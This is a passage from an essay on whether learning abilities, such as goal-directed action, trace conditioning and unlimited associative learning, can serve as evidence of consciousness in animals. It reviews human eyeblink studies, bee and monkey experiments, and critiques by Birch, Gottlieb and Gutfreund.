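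The lever produces no pellets during the test, because otherwise the rat could press it, taste a nasty pellet and learn to stop pressing. Making the rat ill in another cage also prevents it from associating the lever itself with illness. Its behaviour on the first few presses therefore has to come from what it already knew.

A habit would not change in this way. In the simple learning rule from the previous section, an animal stores one value for each choice and updates it only when it makes that choice. The rat did not press the lever while it was learning to dislike the pellets, so the lever's value stays the same and the rat keeps pressing. An animal that acts for a goal calculates the value when it needs it:

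value of pressing = probability that pressing produces a pellet × current value of a pellet.

If a rat gets a pellet half the time it presses a lever, and a pellet is worth 1, pressing is worth 0.5. Once the pellet is worth −1, pressing is worth −0.5, even though the rat has learned nothing new about the lever.

A sick or less hungry rat might do less of everything, so experimenters often train two actions with two different foods and devalue only one of the foods. A rat that knows which action produces which food should reduce only the action that produces the devalued one. Rats can do this after moderate training. After extensive training, they often continue to press for food they no longer want, much as a person may drive towards her office on a Saturday out of habit.

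Pennartz, Farisco and Evers (2019) include goal-directed behaviour of this kind among several indicators of consciousness, none of which they treat as proof on its own. They think conscious experience gives an animal a broad survey of its situation, including its own body, that it can use to plan. A habit requires only a cue and a response, whereas an animal that chooses by considering a future outcome needs some representation of that outcome and its current value.

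In 1991, Balleine and Dickinson found that rats made ill after eating a new food later pressed a lever less for it only if they had tasted it again since the illness. Dickinson and Balleine suggested that an animal has to experience its new reaction to the food before it values the food less, and that allowing this change may be one function of conscious feelings. The rats' behaviour fits this well, but the second taste could also update a stored value without any feeling.

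A few lines of code could multiply a probability by a value, so the argument for animals again depends on whether *people* need consciousness to do it. Dehaene and Naccache offer some indirect support for the view that they do, noting that blindsight patients can point accurately to objects in the blind field when told to guess, but don't spontaneously start actions towards them. But Phillips's explanation of blindsight applies here too, since patients might not act on a faint experience that they don't trust.

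A closer test could adapt the experiment by Pessiglione and colleagues, in which people learned to press a button after some masked symbols. Pressing could bring chocolate after one hidden symbol and crisps after another. Participants would then eat chocolate until they wanted no more, and return to the task without receiving either food. If they pressed less after the chocolate symbol but not after the crisps symbol, awareness of the symbol would not be necessary for using chocolate's new value. If they pressed equally after both, but more than after a symbol that had brought nothing, they would have learned a habit without knowing which food pressing produced. The same people would have to pass the test with visible symbols, after enough training to learn the visible and hidden symbols equally well.

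## Learning across a time gap and unlimited associative learning

Trace conditioning is learning to connect two events separated by a gap, such as a sound and something that happens a second after it ends. It is one of the best-known candidates for a test of consciousness because, in one experiment, people managed it only if they had noticed how the two events were related. It seems much easier than combining two facts learned at different times, as a rat does when it stops pressing a lever for food it has come to dislike, and even a nematode worm can learn across such a gap. A later proposal, unlimited associative learning, requires an animal to have trace conditioning together with several other abilities.

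### A tone, a silence and a puff of air

A puff of air to the eye makes people blink. If a tone regularly comes before the puff, they start to blink at the tone. In delay conditioning, the tone is still playing when the puff arrives. In trace conditioning, the tone stops first, so the brain has to preserve some trace of it. Knuttinen, Power and colleagues (2001), in *Awareness in Classical Differential Eyeblink Conditioning in Young and Aging Humans*, used these timings, among others, in milliseconds from the start of the tone:

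| | Tone | Silence | Puff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 0 to 1,350 | None | 1,250 to 1,350 |
| Trace | 0 to 250 | 250 to 1,250 | 1,250 to 1,350 |

In both procedures, the puff starts 1,250 milliseconds after the tone starts, so people have equally long to prepare a blink. The procedures differ only in whether a silent gap separates the tone from the puff. Delay conditioning depends mainly on the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement. Trace conditioning also needs the hippocampus if the gap is long enough, about half a second in rabbits.

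Clark and Squire (1998), in *Classical Conditioning and Brain Systems*, tested both kinds of learning in healthy volunteers and in patients with amnesia caused by damage to the hippocampus and nearby areas. Participants watched a silent film while they heard two sounds, a tone and a hiss. Only one of the sounds predicted the puff. The experimenters measured learning as

percentage of trials with a blink to the predictive sound − percentage with a blink to the other sound.

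Someone who blinks at everything therefore scores zero.

Afterwards, participants answered true-false questions about the film and the sounds. Seventeen of these were about how the sounds related to the puff, such as whether the tone predicted when the puff would come. Participants who got at least 13 of the 17 right counted as aware. Someone who was guessing would score that high about 2.5% of the time.

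The patients learned at a normal rate in delay conditioning but failed at trace conditioning. Among the volunteers, awareness of the relation made no difference to delay conditioning, but only those who were aware of it learned across the gap. The groups were small, however, and Clark's graphs in *Eyeblink Classical Conditioning, Awareness, and Brain Systems* include only four patients and three to seven volunteers per group.

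### Hearing the tone and noticing what it predicts

All the volunteers could hear the sounds and feel the puffs, but some were unaware of the relation between them. Someone absorbed in the film may hear every tone without realising that a puff follows it, just as people in the contextual cueing experiments saw every letter without noticing that the arrangements recurred. The result therefore does not show that people have to experience a sound to learn what follows it.

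To test that, experimenters have to make the sound itself hard to hear. In 2006, Knight, Nguyen and Bandettini did this with fear conditioning, which they measured by changes in how well the skin conducts electricity. The tones were so quiet that people heard them on only some trials. In delay conditioning, the skin responded to the predictive tone whether or not people heard it, but in trace conditioning it responded only when they heard it. This is closer to what a test of consciousness needs, but an unheard tone probably leaves a weaker signal than a heard one, which may fade before the silence ends.

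A questionnaire given after the session also can't show whether awareness caused the learning. People who paid more attention to the sounds might have become aware of the relation and, separately, learned to blink. In *Conditioning, awareness, and the hippocampus*, a commentary on the 1998 study, LaBar and Disterhoft raised the problem of showing that awareness is necessary. They thought conscious knowledge might be a by-product of learning that depends on the hippocampus, rather than a requirement for it.

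Clark and Squire's next study, *Human Eyeblink Classical Conditioning* (1999), partly addressed this problem by changing people's awareness instead of only measuring it. They told some participants in advance how the sound and the puff were related, and gave others a demanding task so they wouldn't notice. Distracted people could still learn when the sound and the puff overlapped, but not when a gap separated them. But the task also took attention away from the sounds, and holding a sound in memory may require attention even if it does not require awareness. In another experiment from the same laboratory, people had to predict either the puff or their own blink. Only those predicting the puff learned across the gap, perhaps because only they were attending to the relation between the sound and the puff.

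### Whether ordinary conditioning needs awareness too

The volunteers in the 1998 study averaged about 67 years old, and older people find trace conditioning harder. Knuttinen and colleagues therefore tested 69 people aged 20 to 35 and 65 people aged 60 to 75, using the same questionnaire and a Charlie Chaplin film. They confirmed the main result. With a half-second gap, aware people of both ages reached a difference of about 40 percentage points between the two sounds, while unaware people stayed below 10. With a one-second gap, aware young people again reached about 40 points and aware older people about 25, while unaware people learned nothing. Birch lists a 2004 study by Bellebaum and Daum as another successful replication.

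But Knuttinen and colleagues found the same pattern in delay conditioning. People who were aware of the relation reached at least 50 points, while unaware people reached about 10, and everyone who learned to tell the sounds apart was aware. Knuttinen and colleagues also trained another six older people exactly as Clark and Squire had, and got the same result.

The two laboratories counted different blinks. Clark and Squire's group ignored any blink that began more than half a second before the puff, because people might make such blinks on purpose. With the timings in the table, this meant counting blinks only from 750 milliseconds after the start of the tone, whereas Knuttinen and colleagues counted them from 100 milliseconds. A person who has worked out what the tone means may decide to shut her eyes, which would make awareness look important even if unaware people were also learning. *Learning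 and Timing of Voluntary Blink Responses Match Eyeblink Conditioning* (2017) describes the role of deliberate blinking as unresolved. Excluding early blinks may not be enough, because people can produce blinks on request that look like conditioned ones, according to *Effects of working memory load and CS-US intervals on delay eyeblink conditioning* (2023).

In *Awareness is necessary for differential trace and delay eyeblink conditioning in humans* (2011), Lovibond and colleagues reported two further experiments using Clark and Squire's procedure. Only aware people learned, with or without a time gap.

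Some earlier studies had also found no delay conditioning without awareness. Manns, Clark and Squire responded in 2002 that telling two sounds apart might sometimes need the hippocampus, so a single sound would be a better test. In their single-sound experiment, published in 2001, awareness scores correlated with blinking at 0.49 in trace conditioning and −0.13 in delay conditioning. The difference between these correlations is large, but each group had only 20 people, and the usual approximation gives a p-value of about 0.05.

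Weidemann, Lovibond and colleagues (2013), in *The role of contingency awareness in single-cue human eyeblink conditioning*, tried the same approach with 166 students. When there is only one sound, people normally notice almost at once that the tone predicts the puff, so the experimenters disguised the relation. Participants heard letters spoken at different volumes and had to say which letter matched the volume of the tone. A third of the puffs came without a tone. Participants also pressed a button when they expected a puff, which let the experimenters estimate when 79 of them had noticed the relation.

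Aware people learned better than unaware people, by about the same amount in delay and trace conditioning. Blinking to the tone also increased once people started to expect the puff. The experimenters counted only blinks in the last half-second before the puff, so Knuttinen's more generous scoring can't fully explain the disagreement.

Weidemann and colleagues overstate their case when they say there was little evidence of learning without awareness. People who counted as unaware under their main definition blinked slightly more when the tone played (p = 0.055). The difference shrank under a stricter definition, which may have removed people with some awareness but also left only 37 people across both procedures, too few to rule out learning. Other measures also show signs of unaware learning. In the fear-conditioning study *Eye Movements Index Implicit Memory Expression in Fear Conditioning*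 (Hopkins, Schultz and colleagues, 2015), people looked disproportionately at the object that signalled a shock even before they knew what it meant.

### After four puffs in a row

The best evidence that delay and trace conditioning differ comes from Clark, Manns and Squire (2001), whose experiment did not rely on sorting participants into aware and unaware groups. They followed a tone with a puff of air on half of the trials, with runs of up to four trials in a row with or without a puff. Before each trial, participants rated how likely a puff was.

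After several puffs in a row, people thought another was less likely, much as gamblers expect black after a run of red. A simple learning rule that strengthens a link after each puff predicts the opposite, that people should blink more after such a run.

In delay conditioning, people blinked more after a run of puffs, even though they expected the next puff less. In trace conditioning, they blinked more when they expected a puff. So the same false belief influenced learned blinks only when there was a gap between the tone and the puff. The experiment shows that blinking can go against a person's conscious expectation in delay conditioning, which is hard to explain if one conscious system produces both the blink and the expectation. It does not show that anyone can learn without awareness, because participants were aware of the tone and the puff in both procedures.

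The amnesic patients' normal learning in delay conditioning is also evidence against a single system. However, a patient who noticed the relation during the session might have forgotten it before the questionnaire.

Researchers similarly disagree about whether people can learn unconsciously which actions bring rewards. Pessiglione's experiment with masked symbols seemed to show that people can learn this without seeing the symbols. Skora, Livermore and colleagues published a registered replication in 2023. Using the original methods, they again found apparent learning but could not confirm that everyone had been unaware of the symbols. When they adjusted the display for each person and checked awareness on every trial, the data favoured the absence of unconscious learning. This weakens what had seemed the most troublesome finding for the idea that people need awareness to learn a new policy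 for choosing actions.

### What is left of the trace test

*In the Blink of an Eye* (2012) reports that researchers largely agree that trace conditioning depends on awareness of the relation between the stimuli, and that they mainly dispute whether delay conditioning does too. Birch points out that consciousness could help with both. But the test is much weaker if delay conditioning also needs awareness.

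If unaware people learn nothing in either procedure, they may have ignored the sounds. Their failure with the gap would then not show whether learning across the gap requires consciousness.

The inference from humans to animals faces another problem. A rat's spinal cord can learn to avoid a shock even when disconnected from the brain. If people need awareness for even the simplest conditioning, then either spinal cords have some awareness too or animals can learn without consciousness in ways that people cannot. Anyone who accepts the second possibility for simple learning needs a reason to reject it for learning across a time gap.

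### Patients who cannot say whether they are aware

In 2009, Tristan Bekinschtein and colleagues tested trace conditioning in patients who were in a vegetative or minimally conscious state and could not report awareness. Some patients learned. The muscles around the eye became increasingly active between the tone that predicted an air puff and the puff itself, but were much less active after a tone that predicted nothing. Healthy volunteers under the anaesthetic propofol did not learn. Patients who learned were more likely to recover.

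Bekinschtein and colleagues suggested that these patients might have some conscious processing that the usual bedside examinations had missed. That is plausible, but the experiment can't also be evidence that trace conditioning requires consciousness, because the conclusion about the patients depends on that claim. The link between learning and recovery doesn't settle whether the patients were conscious, since learning was also related to how much of the cortex had wasted away. Patients with healthier brains might both learn more and recover more often, whether or not they were conscious at the time.

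The results from the anaesthetised volunteers fit the idea that learning across a time gap needs consciousness, although propofol also impairs much else in the brain. The results from the sleepers are harder to reconcile with this idea, because they learned which tone came before a pleasant smell. They would fit if the sleepers were conscious of the stimuli.

### Short gaps in small brains

*Trace conditioning* (Rivi, Ponkshe and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that honeybees, fruit flies and even the nematode *C. elegans* can connect events separated by seconds.

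Grover and colleagues (2022) trained fruit flies to connect an image with a punishment that came after a gap. Neurons in a central part of the fly's brain stayed active after the image disappeared, and this activity lasted longer as training went on. A brief puff of air during the gap weakened the activity, and the flies learned less well.

This resembles what happens when people do a distracting task. But a distraction can disrupt any process that has to last, whether or not it is conscious. The fly's sensitivity to distraction shows that its brain keeps a fragile record of the image, and perhaps that it has something like attention, but not that the fly experiences the image or remembers it consciously.

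The pond snail *Lymnaea stagnalis* can learn to avoid a taste when something unpleasant follows minutes or hours later. Rivi and colleagues say that direct evidence of standard trace conditioning in these snails is limited. Learning to avoid tastes may use slower chemical changes that reflect how important the food is to the animal, and the snail may encounter few other tastes in between that could confuse it. Rivi and colleagues propose experiments that add distractions and vary the gap from 15 seconds to five minutes. A snail that connects a taste with illness hours later therefore doesn't necessarily show more of the relevant ability than a person who connects a tone with a puff of air one second later.

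A simple process can let an animal learn across a short gap without storing the fact that one event follows the other. Suppose that a stimulus leaves activity that halves every second, and that the animal learns in proportion to whatever remains when the reward or punishment arrives. Half would remain after one second and about 3% after five, so the animal would learn quickly across a one-second gap and slowly across a five-second one.

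Such an animal would respond as soon as the stimulus appeared, because it could not time the outcome from the fading activity alone. Rivi and colleagues call this partial trace conditioning. In full trace conditioning, the animal responds at about the right time, as honeybees did in one recent experiment. Good timing is more impressive, but it is not by itself a sign of awareness, because people also time their blinks well in delay conditioning, for which the cerebellum may be enough.

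### Five abilities and one new flower

Simona Ginsburg, a neurobiologist, and Eva Jablonka, an evolutionary theorist, think consciousness goes with a much more open-ended kind of learning. They call it unlimited associative learning because an animal capable of it can learn about a practically limitless number of stimuli and actions. In *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning*, Bronfman, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2016) define it by three abilities: learning about compound stimuli, learning about new stimuli, and using earlier learning as the basis for further learning. As Gottlieb (2024) describes in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the Theory-Light Approach to Non-human Consciousness*, a 2020 paper by Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka adds learning across time gaps and revising the value of what has been learned.

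As an illustration, imagine a bee among artificial flowers that are blue or yellow, smell of lemon or mint, and have rough or smooth petals. Smooth flowers never contain sugar. Rough ones follow this pattern:

| | Lemon | Mint |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | Sugar | Nothing |
| Yellow | Nothing | Sugar |

A bee with unlimited associative learning should be able to do the following:

1. **Learn about something new.** The bee has no inborn reaction to blue, rough, lemon-scented flowers and has never found food in one.
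2. **Learn the combination.** As with the crickets that learned opposite rules in the light and in the dark, adding up a separate value for each feature won't solve the problem.
3. **Bridge a gap.** The experimenter now gives the sugar a few seconds after the bee has left the flower, and the bee still learns which flower predicted it.
4. **Build on what it has learned.** A striped post starts to appear just before the blue, lemon-scented flower, on trials without sugar. The bee begins to approach the post, which has never come with food. This is called second-order conditioning.
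5. **Revise the value.** The flower begins to produce bitter quinine, and the bee stops visiting it. Reversal learning is one form of this ability.

Ten colours, ten smells and ten textures make only 30 features to learn about, but 1,000 combinations of colour, smell and texture. An animal that can learn about only a few built-in combinations would soon meet one it can't learn about. Bronfman and colleagues accept that every species finds some combinations harder to learn than others, so "unlimited" means only that an animal can learn far more combinations than it will ever need.

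The definition excludes some animals that do well on simpler tests. *C. elegans* can learn across a gap of seconds, but nobody has shown that it can learn about a combination of stimuli as distinct from its parts. The sea slug *Aplysia* can change how strongly it reacts to stimuli that already trigger a reflex, but Bronfman and colleagues do not think it can learn about a new one.

Ginsburg and Jablonka attribute the full ability to all vertebrates, many arthropods (the group that includes insects and crabs) and some cephalopods, such as octopuses. *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness* (Birch, 2019), a review of their book, says this goes beyond the evidence. Honeybees can learn about new visual combinations and can do second-order conditioning with odours. At the time of the review, nobody had tested whether they could do second-order conditioning with new combinations, which the definition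 requires. Showing each ability in a separate experiment does not establish that bees can combine them.

### A marker of a transition

The reasoning behind the proposal comes from work on the origin of life. The Hungarian chemist Tibor Gánti tried to describe the simplest possible living system and suggested that one of its abilities could mark the transition from non-living matter to life. He and later researchers chose unlimited heredity, the ability to pass on a practically endless variety of traits. A system with this ability needs a way to store information, a metabolism to keep itself going and a boundary to hold it together, so the ability is a sign that all three are present.

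An organism can be alive without being capable of unlimited heredity. A mule, for example, is almost always sterile. Similarly, a person with severe amnesia is conscious even if she can learn hardly anything new, and a healthy person stays conscious when she stops learning. Ginsburg and Jablonka therefore use unlimited associative learning to identify animals whose ancestors had already made the transition to consciousness. An animal without the ability might still be conscious. They think this transition happened separately in vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods, beginning more than 500 million years ago.

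The 2020 paper lists eight capacities that this kind of learning is supposed to require. The table illustrates them with the imaginary bee.

| Capacity | What it might do for the bee |
|---|---|
| Binding | Treat blue, lemon and rough as features of one flower |
| Global accessibility | Make information from sight, smell, touch and memory available to the same processes |
| Selective attention | Pick out the flower from its surroundings |
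| Intentionality | Have internal states that represent the flower |
| Integration over time | Keep a record of the flower until the sugar arrives |
| An evaluative system | Decide how good the flower is and change that value |
| Agency and embodiment | Act with its own body and learn from the results |
| A distinction between self and other | Tell a moving flower from the effect of its own flight |

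Ginsburg, Jablonka and Birch claim that researchers who disagree about which of these eight are necessary for consciousness would still agree that an animal with all of them is conscious. They do not claim that any one of the eight is enough.

### What people can learn without awareness

According to Birch, no experiment had directly tested whether people need awareness for unlimited associative learning, but some parts of this ability seem to work without awareness. In an experiment by Lipp and colleagues, people learned to fear a hidden picture of a wallaby that came before an electric shock. The picture was new in the relevant sense and combined several features, so the experiment covers two of the three abilities in the original definition. An experiment by Scott and colleagues, which used hidden names and professions that were also new combinations, comes about as close to testing unlimited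 associative learning without awareness.

Second-order conditioning is the part that lacks evidence, as Birch knew of no experiment that had either shown it with hidden stimuli or looked for it and failed to find it. He suggests that second-order conditioning alone might need consciousness, even with simple and familiar stimuli. That would be an easier test to use with animals, but it would extend the evidence for consciousness to snails, which can do some second-order conditioning.

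The evidence from humans is mixed. *One Link to Link Them All* (2024) reports that people's awareness of the relations between stimuli strongly influenced whether one stimulus could trigger a response indirectly, through its link with another. Like most of the eyeblink studies, however, it concerned awareness of the relations, not of the stimuli themselves. By contrast, Thomas Reber and colleagues found that hidden pairs of words could influence people's judgements of two words linked only through a third. If that result is reliable, people can connect things indirectly without seeing them, though the experiment involved no reward or punishment.

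### From eight capacities to experience

We can conclude that an animal with unlimited associative learning is conscious only if that learning requires the eight capacities and those capacities are enough for consciousness.

The first step is plausible for animals, which have to learn while moving a body around, but it does not hold for every possible learner. A short program could receive the colour, smell and texture of each flower as numbers, store a value for each combination and update it after a delay. It would have no body to distinguish from the rest of the world. Bronfman and colleagues base their argument on how different groups of animals carry out this learning, so the program is not a counterexample to what they say about animals. But it does mean that researchers need evidence about how an animal's brain does the task, as well as evidence from its behaviour.

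The second step is more controversial. Richard Brown, Joseph LeDoux and David Rosenthal criticised it in a 2021 commentary, *The extra ingredient*. They defend higher-order theories, which hold that consciousness requires awareness of one's own mental states, and nothing on the list provides that awareness. An animal can distinguish its own body from a flower without representing that it is *seeing* the flower. On a higher-order theory, an animal could therefore have all eight capacities without having any conscious experiences. Brown, LeDoux and Rosenthal also find the list rather disparate, as Gottlieb mentions.

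Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka answered the same year in *The learning-consciousness connection*. They present a simple design for a system capable of unlimited associative learning to show how the capacities on the list fit together, and they explain why they discount higher-order theories.

The design answers the complaint that the list is a jumble well, because it gives a reason to expect the capacities to occur together. It does not answer the main objection, which is that a system can be well integrated and still lack awareness of its own states. To answer that, Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka have to argue that higher-order theories are wrong. They may be right, but they can then no longer say that researchers on all sides already agree that the eight capacities are enough. Gottlieb goes further and argues that this kind of learning is clearly evidence of consciousness on only a handful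 of theories.

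## Whether several tests together show more than one

In 2020, the same year as the paper on unlimited associative learning, Birch published a looser proposal of his own. It starts from the facilitation hypothesis, which is that conscious perception of a stimulus makes a cluster of abilities easier to apply to that stimulus than unconscious perception does, all else being equal. Birch gives no fixed list of these abilities and does not claim that any set of them is enough for consciousness.

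Someone can accept this hypothesis without choosing a theory of consciousness, but she has to reject the view that experience makes no difference to how people think or act. Birch argues against that view by pointing out that people can report what they perceive consciously but not what they perceive unconsciously, which is hard to explain if experiences have no effects. Accepting the hypothesis also requires believing that unconscious perception exists. If all supposed cases of it are really faint conscious perception, as Phillips thinks blindsight is, there is nothing to compare conscious perception with, as Gottlieb notes.

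Birch wants a cluster of abilities because a critic can explain away any single one. According to *Animal sentience* (2022), a honeybee's ability to connect an odour with a later reward is not strong evidence by itself. The paper aims to add other abilities that awareness makes easier in people, such as learning which actions bring rewards. Birch compares the abilities to the symptoms of a disease. A doctor who finds a fever, a cough and aching muscles has better evidence of flu than one who finds only a fever.

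### Looking for the cluster in an animal

Birch's procedure has four steps:

1. Find abilities that awareness makes easier in humans. His candidates are learning across a time gap, rapid reversal learning and learning across the senses.
2. Look for those abilities in the animal. It won't be able to report its experiences, but it may have a good part of the cluster.
3. Find a way of hiding a stimulus, such as masking or distraction, that removes one of the abilities.
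4. Check whether the same method also removes the others, while leaving simpler abilities intact, such as learning about two stimuli that overlap in time.

When Birch wrote, experiments had shown bees completing part of the second step. Honeybees had learned that an odour predicted sugar about five seconds later, but there was no evidence that they had learned the length of the gap, and some of the odour may have lingered until the sugar came. A more recent experiment did find well-timed responses. Bumblebees can learn intervals. Boisvert and Sherry gave them one sugar reward and then another after 6, 12 or 36 seconds. The bees began to extend the proboscis about a third of the way through the interval, and did so more often as the second reward approached. This wasn't trace conditioning, because the first stimulus was food rather than a neutral signal.

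Honeybees and bumblebees can both reverse a learned relation quickly, but over a series of reversals bumblebees seem to get better and honeybees worse. The experiments in which bees matched scent patterns to visual patterns, or shapes by touch and sight, used bumblebees. Much of the apparent cluster therefore comes from combining results from different species. Nobody had yet masked the stimuli in any of these tasks.

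### Masking a stimulus for an animal that cannot report it

Experimenters know that a mask works on people because people say they saw nothing. With a bee, they would have to rely on the pattern of results. Birch thinks that if one mask removed learning across a gap, reversal learning and learning across the senses, but spared simple conditioning, this would support both the conclusion that the mask had removed awareness and the conclusion that the three abilities depend on awareness.

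The researcher can use the abilities to check the mask and the mask to check the abilities without arguing in a circle, because the results could easily turn out otherwise. The mask might remove learning across a gap and leave reversal learning untouched, or it might remove simple conditioning too. Crossing answers in a crossword similarly support each other, and that is no reason to distrust them, because a wrong answer usually conflicts with others in the grid.

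The pattern would be good evidence that the animal processes stimuli in two ways, only one of which supports the whole cluster. The researcher still has to rely on the resemblance to people to conclude that processing in that way involves experience.

As in the human experiments, a weak signal could also produce the pattern, because demanding abilities may fail before easy ones. Making the simple task harder could test this. Bees could learn to distinguish two very similar colours that overlap in time with the reward. Experimenters would choose the colours so that dimming the light harms this learning as much as it harms learning across a gap before the reward. If a mask then removed only the learning across a gap, a weak signal would be an unlikely explanation.

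### How much three markers are worth

Take an animal that a researcher thinks has a 20% chance of being conscious, which is the same as odds of 1 to 4. She finds three markers, each three times as likely in a conscious animal as in an unconscious one. If the markers are independent, each multiplies the odds by three:

1/4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27/4.

Odds of 27 to 4 equal a probability of 27/31, or about 87%. "Independent" here means that an unconscious animal with one of the markers is no more likely than other unconscious animals to have the rest, and the same is true among conscious animals.

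But all three abilities might come from a good short-term memory. It could hold a tone until the puff of air arrives, a shape seen in the light until the animal touches something in the dark, and the last few rewards until a reversal becomes obvious. If such a memory can work without conscious experience and always produces all three abilities, the second and third markers add no evidence to the first. The odds that the animal is conscious are then 1/4 × 3 = 3/4, a probability of only about 43%.

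This creates a difficulty for Birch, who is looking for abilities that vary together within an experiment, over an animal's life, between members of a species and between species. We would expect this pattern if consciousness helps with all of them, just as fever and cough go together because flu causes both, but an unconscious memory system would equally produce it. A survey of species can't tell the two explanations apart, because nobody knows in advance which animals are conscious.

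So the masking result has to do most of the work. How much it adds depends on how often an unconscious animal would show the same pattern. With invented numbers:

| Evidence | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Three independent markers | 27 to 4 | 87% |
| Three markers from one mechanism | 3 to 4 | 43% |
| The same, plus a masking pattern six times likelier if the animal is conscious | 18 to 4 | 82% |
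| The same, plus a masking pattern 1.5 times likelier if the animal is conscious | 4.5 to 4 | 53% |

The last row is roughly where a researcher would be if weak signals often produced the pattern by themselves.

### Monkeys and the cue on the wrong side

Nobody seems to have carried out Birch's whole procedure in any species. The nearest existing work uses a single kind of task, but it compares visible and hidden stimuli in rhesus macaques. Ben-Haim, Dal Monte and colleagues report seven experiments, with four monkeys and 145 people, in *Disentangling perceptual awareness from nonconscious processing in rhesus monkeys*, and summarise the research in *Unfolding Conscious Awareness from Non-Conscious Perception in Non-Human Animals* (2021).

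In the main task, a star appeared on one side of a screen, then a target appeared on the other. The monkey or person had to look at the target. The star lasted either 250 milliseconds or only 17 or 33, and people said they had not seen the brief stars. In a baseline condition, stars appeared on both sides, so they did not show where the target would appear.

After a visible star, both species found the target faster than in the baseline condition, because they had learned to expect it on the side opposite the star. After a brief star, both were slower than baseline, because the star drew their attention to the wrong place and they did not learn to discount it.

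Another version used two treasure chests. A star marked one chest, and the reward was always in the other. The 36 participants quickly learned to pick the unmarked chest when they could see the star. When they couldn't, they were right less than half the time (p = 0.021). Monkeys also learned from visible cues, but with brief cues they were right on only 43.5% of trials and did not improve over hundreds of attempts. A monkey that followed the cue on 13% of trials and guessed on the rest would score 43.5%, so the cue's effect was small, but a score that low would rarely occur by chance (p = 0.00018).

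The score was below the 50% we would expect if the brief cues did nothing, so we know they had some effect. Partial awareness is also less of a worry than usual, for the same reason as in the exclusion tasks: a monkey that noticed the star should have done better, not worse. This matters because very brief cues may not be wholly invisible. In *To look or not to look*, people located a 16-millisecond cue more often than expected by chance, though one of the two experiments gave weak evidence for chance performance.

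Signal strength is the main problem, because a star cue shown for 250 milliseconds gives the brain far more to learn from than one shown for 17. In *Separating conscious and unconscious perception in animals*, Crump and Birch describe two ways Ben-Haim and colleagues dealt with this in people. In one variation, they told some participants about the brief cues partway through. Many of these participants then began to see the cues and did almost as well as with the long ones, although the cues had not changed. In another, people knew the rule from the start, so they had nothing to learn. They still scored above chance when they reported seeing the cue and below chance when they did not.

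Telling people about a cue also makes them attend to it, and attention can strengthen the brain's response, so the first control is weaker than it looks. The second control does more to show that slow learning isn't the whole explanation. Neither control is possible with monkeys. Crump and Birch accept the argument by analogy from people to macaques because human and macaque brains are so alike, but they point out that this similarity already made it very plausible that macaques are conscious. A critic could reasonably say that signal strength alone explains a bee's performance.

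### Two objections to the monkey experiment

Ben-Haim and colleagues describe their result as a double dissociation, which researchers often take as strong evidence of two separate systems. Hampton, in *Animal consciousness*, objects that a double dissociation needs two manipulations with opposite effects on two measures. Ben-Haim and colleagues changed only the duration of the cue and used one kind of task. Hampton is right about the term, and the point matters because a single process could draw the animal's eyes towards a weak cue and allow it to learn from a strong one.

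He also asks why looking away from a star should require consciousness when people can learn grammars and complicated movements unconsciously. He thinks that without an account of what consciousness contributes, another resemblance between humans and monkeys adds little to the several already known. For example, monkeys with damage to the primary visual cortex can locate a stimulus that they fail to report, much as blindsight patients do.

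Gutfreund (2024), in *Neuroscience of animal consciousness*, goes further and calls the argument circular. Human reports show that people are aware of the long cues, but the experiment was supposed to test whether an animal that responds like a person also has experiences like a person's. His alternative explanation is that a noticeable stimulus enters working memory, where the brain can use it to override a reflex, with or without experience. He considers the problem unsolvable in principle.

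Gutfreund is right that the argument has a gap, but he goes too far in saying that the results are equally consistent with learning without awareness. Two explanations can both fit a result without being equally likely. To claim that the result should not change anyone's mind at all, he would have to show that an unconscious monkey was as likely to produce it as a conscious one. Birch replies to critics of this kind that they are objecting to any use of cognitive science to study consciousness, in humans as much as in animals. That isn't quite fair to Gutfreund, who accepts people's reports of their own experiences and doubts only the inference from people to animals that can't report theirs.

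### One threshold for many tasks

Crump and Birch propose a better experiment for bees, crabs and octopuses. The experimenter would vary a cue's duration gradually, instead of comparing one long cue with one short one, and look for a sudden change in performance, perhaps at about 50 milliseconds. She would then check whether the change came at the same duration in other tasks, such as trace conditioning, reversal learning, judging one's own certainty and interpreting three-dimensional scenes.

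If signal strength were the whole explanation, different tasks should need different durations. Suppose d′ rises by 0.5 for every 30 milliseconds, and one task needs a d′ of 0.5 and another 1.5. Performance should then improve at 30 milliseconds in the first task and at 90 milliseconds in the second. If both improved suddenly at 50 milliseconds, something other than the difficulty of the tasks would have to explain it.

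A working memory that admits only signals above a certain strength would also produce a shared threshold, and Gutfreund could say that such a memory need not involve experience. So the experiment could largely answer the objection about signal strength without answering Gutfreund's. It would still be much better evidence than the monkey study, because it would test whether a range of abilities depends on the same event in the brain.

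Nobody seems to have published such a result, or even a version of the original task in a more distant species. According to the Yale Daily News article *Yale study explores visual consciousness in rhesus monkeys*, the team was working on related studies with dogs and planned similar experiments with fish.

### Whether the approach depends on a theory after all

Birch calls his approach "theory-light", meaning that people with very different theories of consciousness could accept its results. Gottlieb thinks that when the markers are forms of learning, the approach only seems theory-light. He illustrates this with an invented ability called "schlearning". The claim that consciousness makes schlearning easier doesn't mention any theory, but if only one theory is compatible with that claim, anyone who uses schlearning as a marker is relying on that theory.

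Gottlieb then considers learning across a time gap. Distraction disrupts this learning, so the animal has to attend to the stimuli, and it has to keep the first one in working memory. On his account, having something in working memory means having it in the global workspace, so the learning indicates global access. He extends this argument to rapid reversal learning and the other parts of unlimited associative learning, since they are supposed to depend on overlapping mechanisms.

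Next he asks when global access would count as *evidence* of consciousness. He borrows a requirement from the philosopher Peter Achinstein, that evidence must have an explanatory connection with what it supports. A man who takes his wife's birth control pills is almost certain not to become pregnant, but the pills are not evidence that he won't, because they have nothing to do with it. Gottlieb takes this to mean that global access is evidence of consciousness only if one of them helps to explain the other. He finds that few theories connect them in this way:

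| Theory | Does global access help explain consciousness, or the reverse? |
|---|---|
| Global workspace | Yes. A perception becomes conscious by entering the workspace. |
| Jesse Prinz's attention theory | Yes. Attention makes a perception conscious and available to working memory. |
| Hakwan Lau's perceptual reality monitoring | Plausibly. The mechanism that makes a perception conscious also passes it on to thought. |
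| Other higher-order theories | No. People can hold something in working memory without being aware of their own state. |
| Recurrent processing | No. Each can occur without the other. |
| Integrated information | Doubtful. Consciousness has no particular psychological function. |
| Michael Graziano's attention schema | Unclear. The theory mainly explains why people *claim* to be conscious. |
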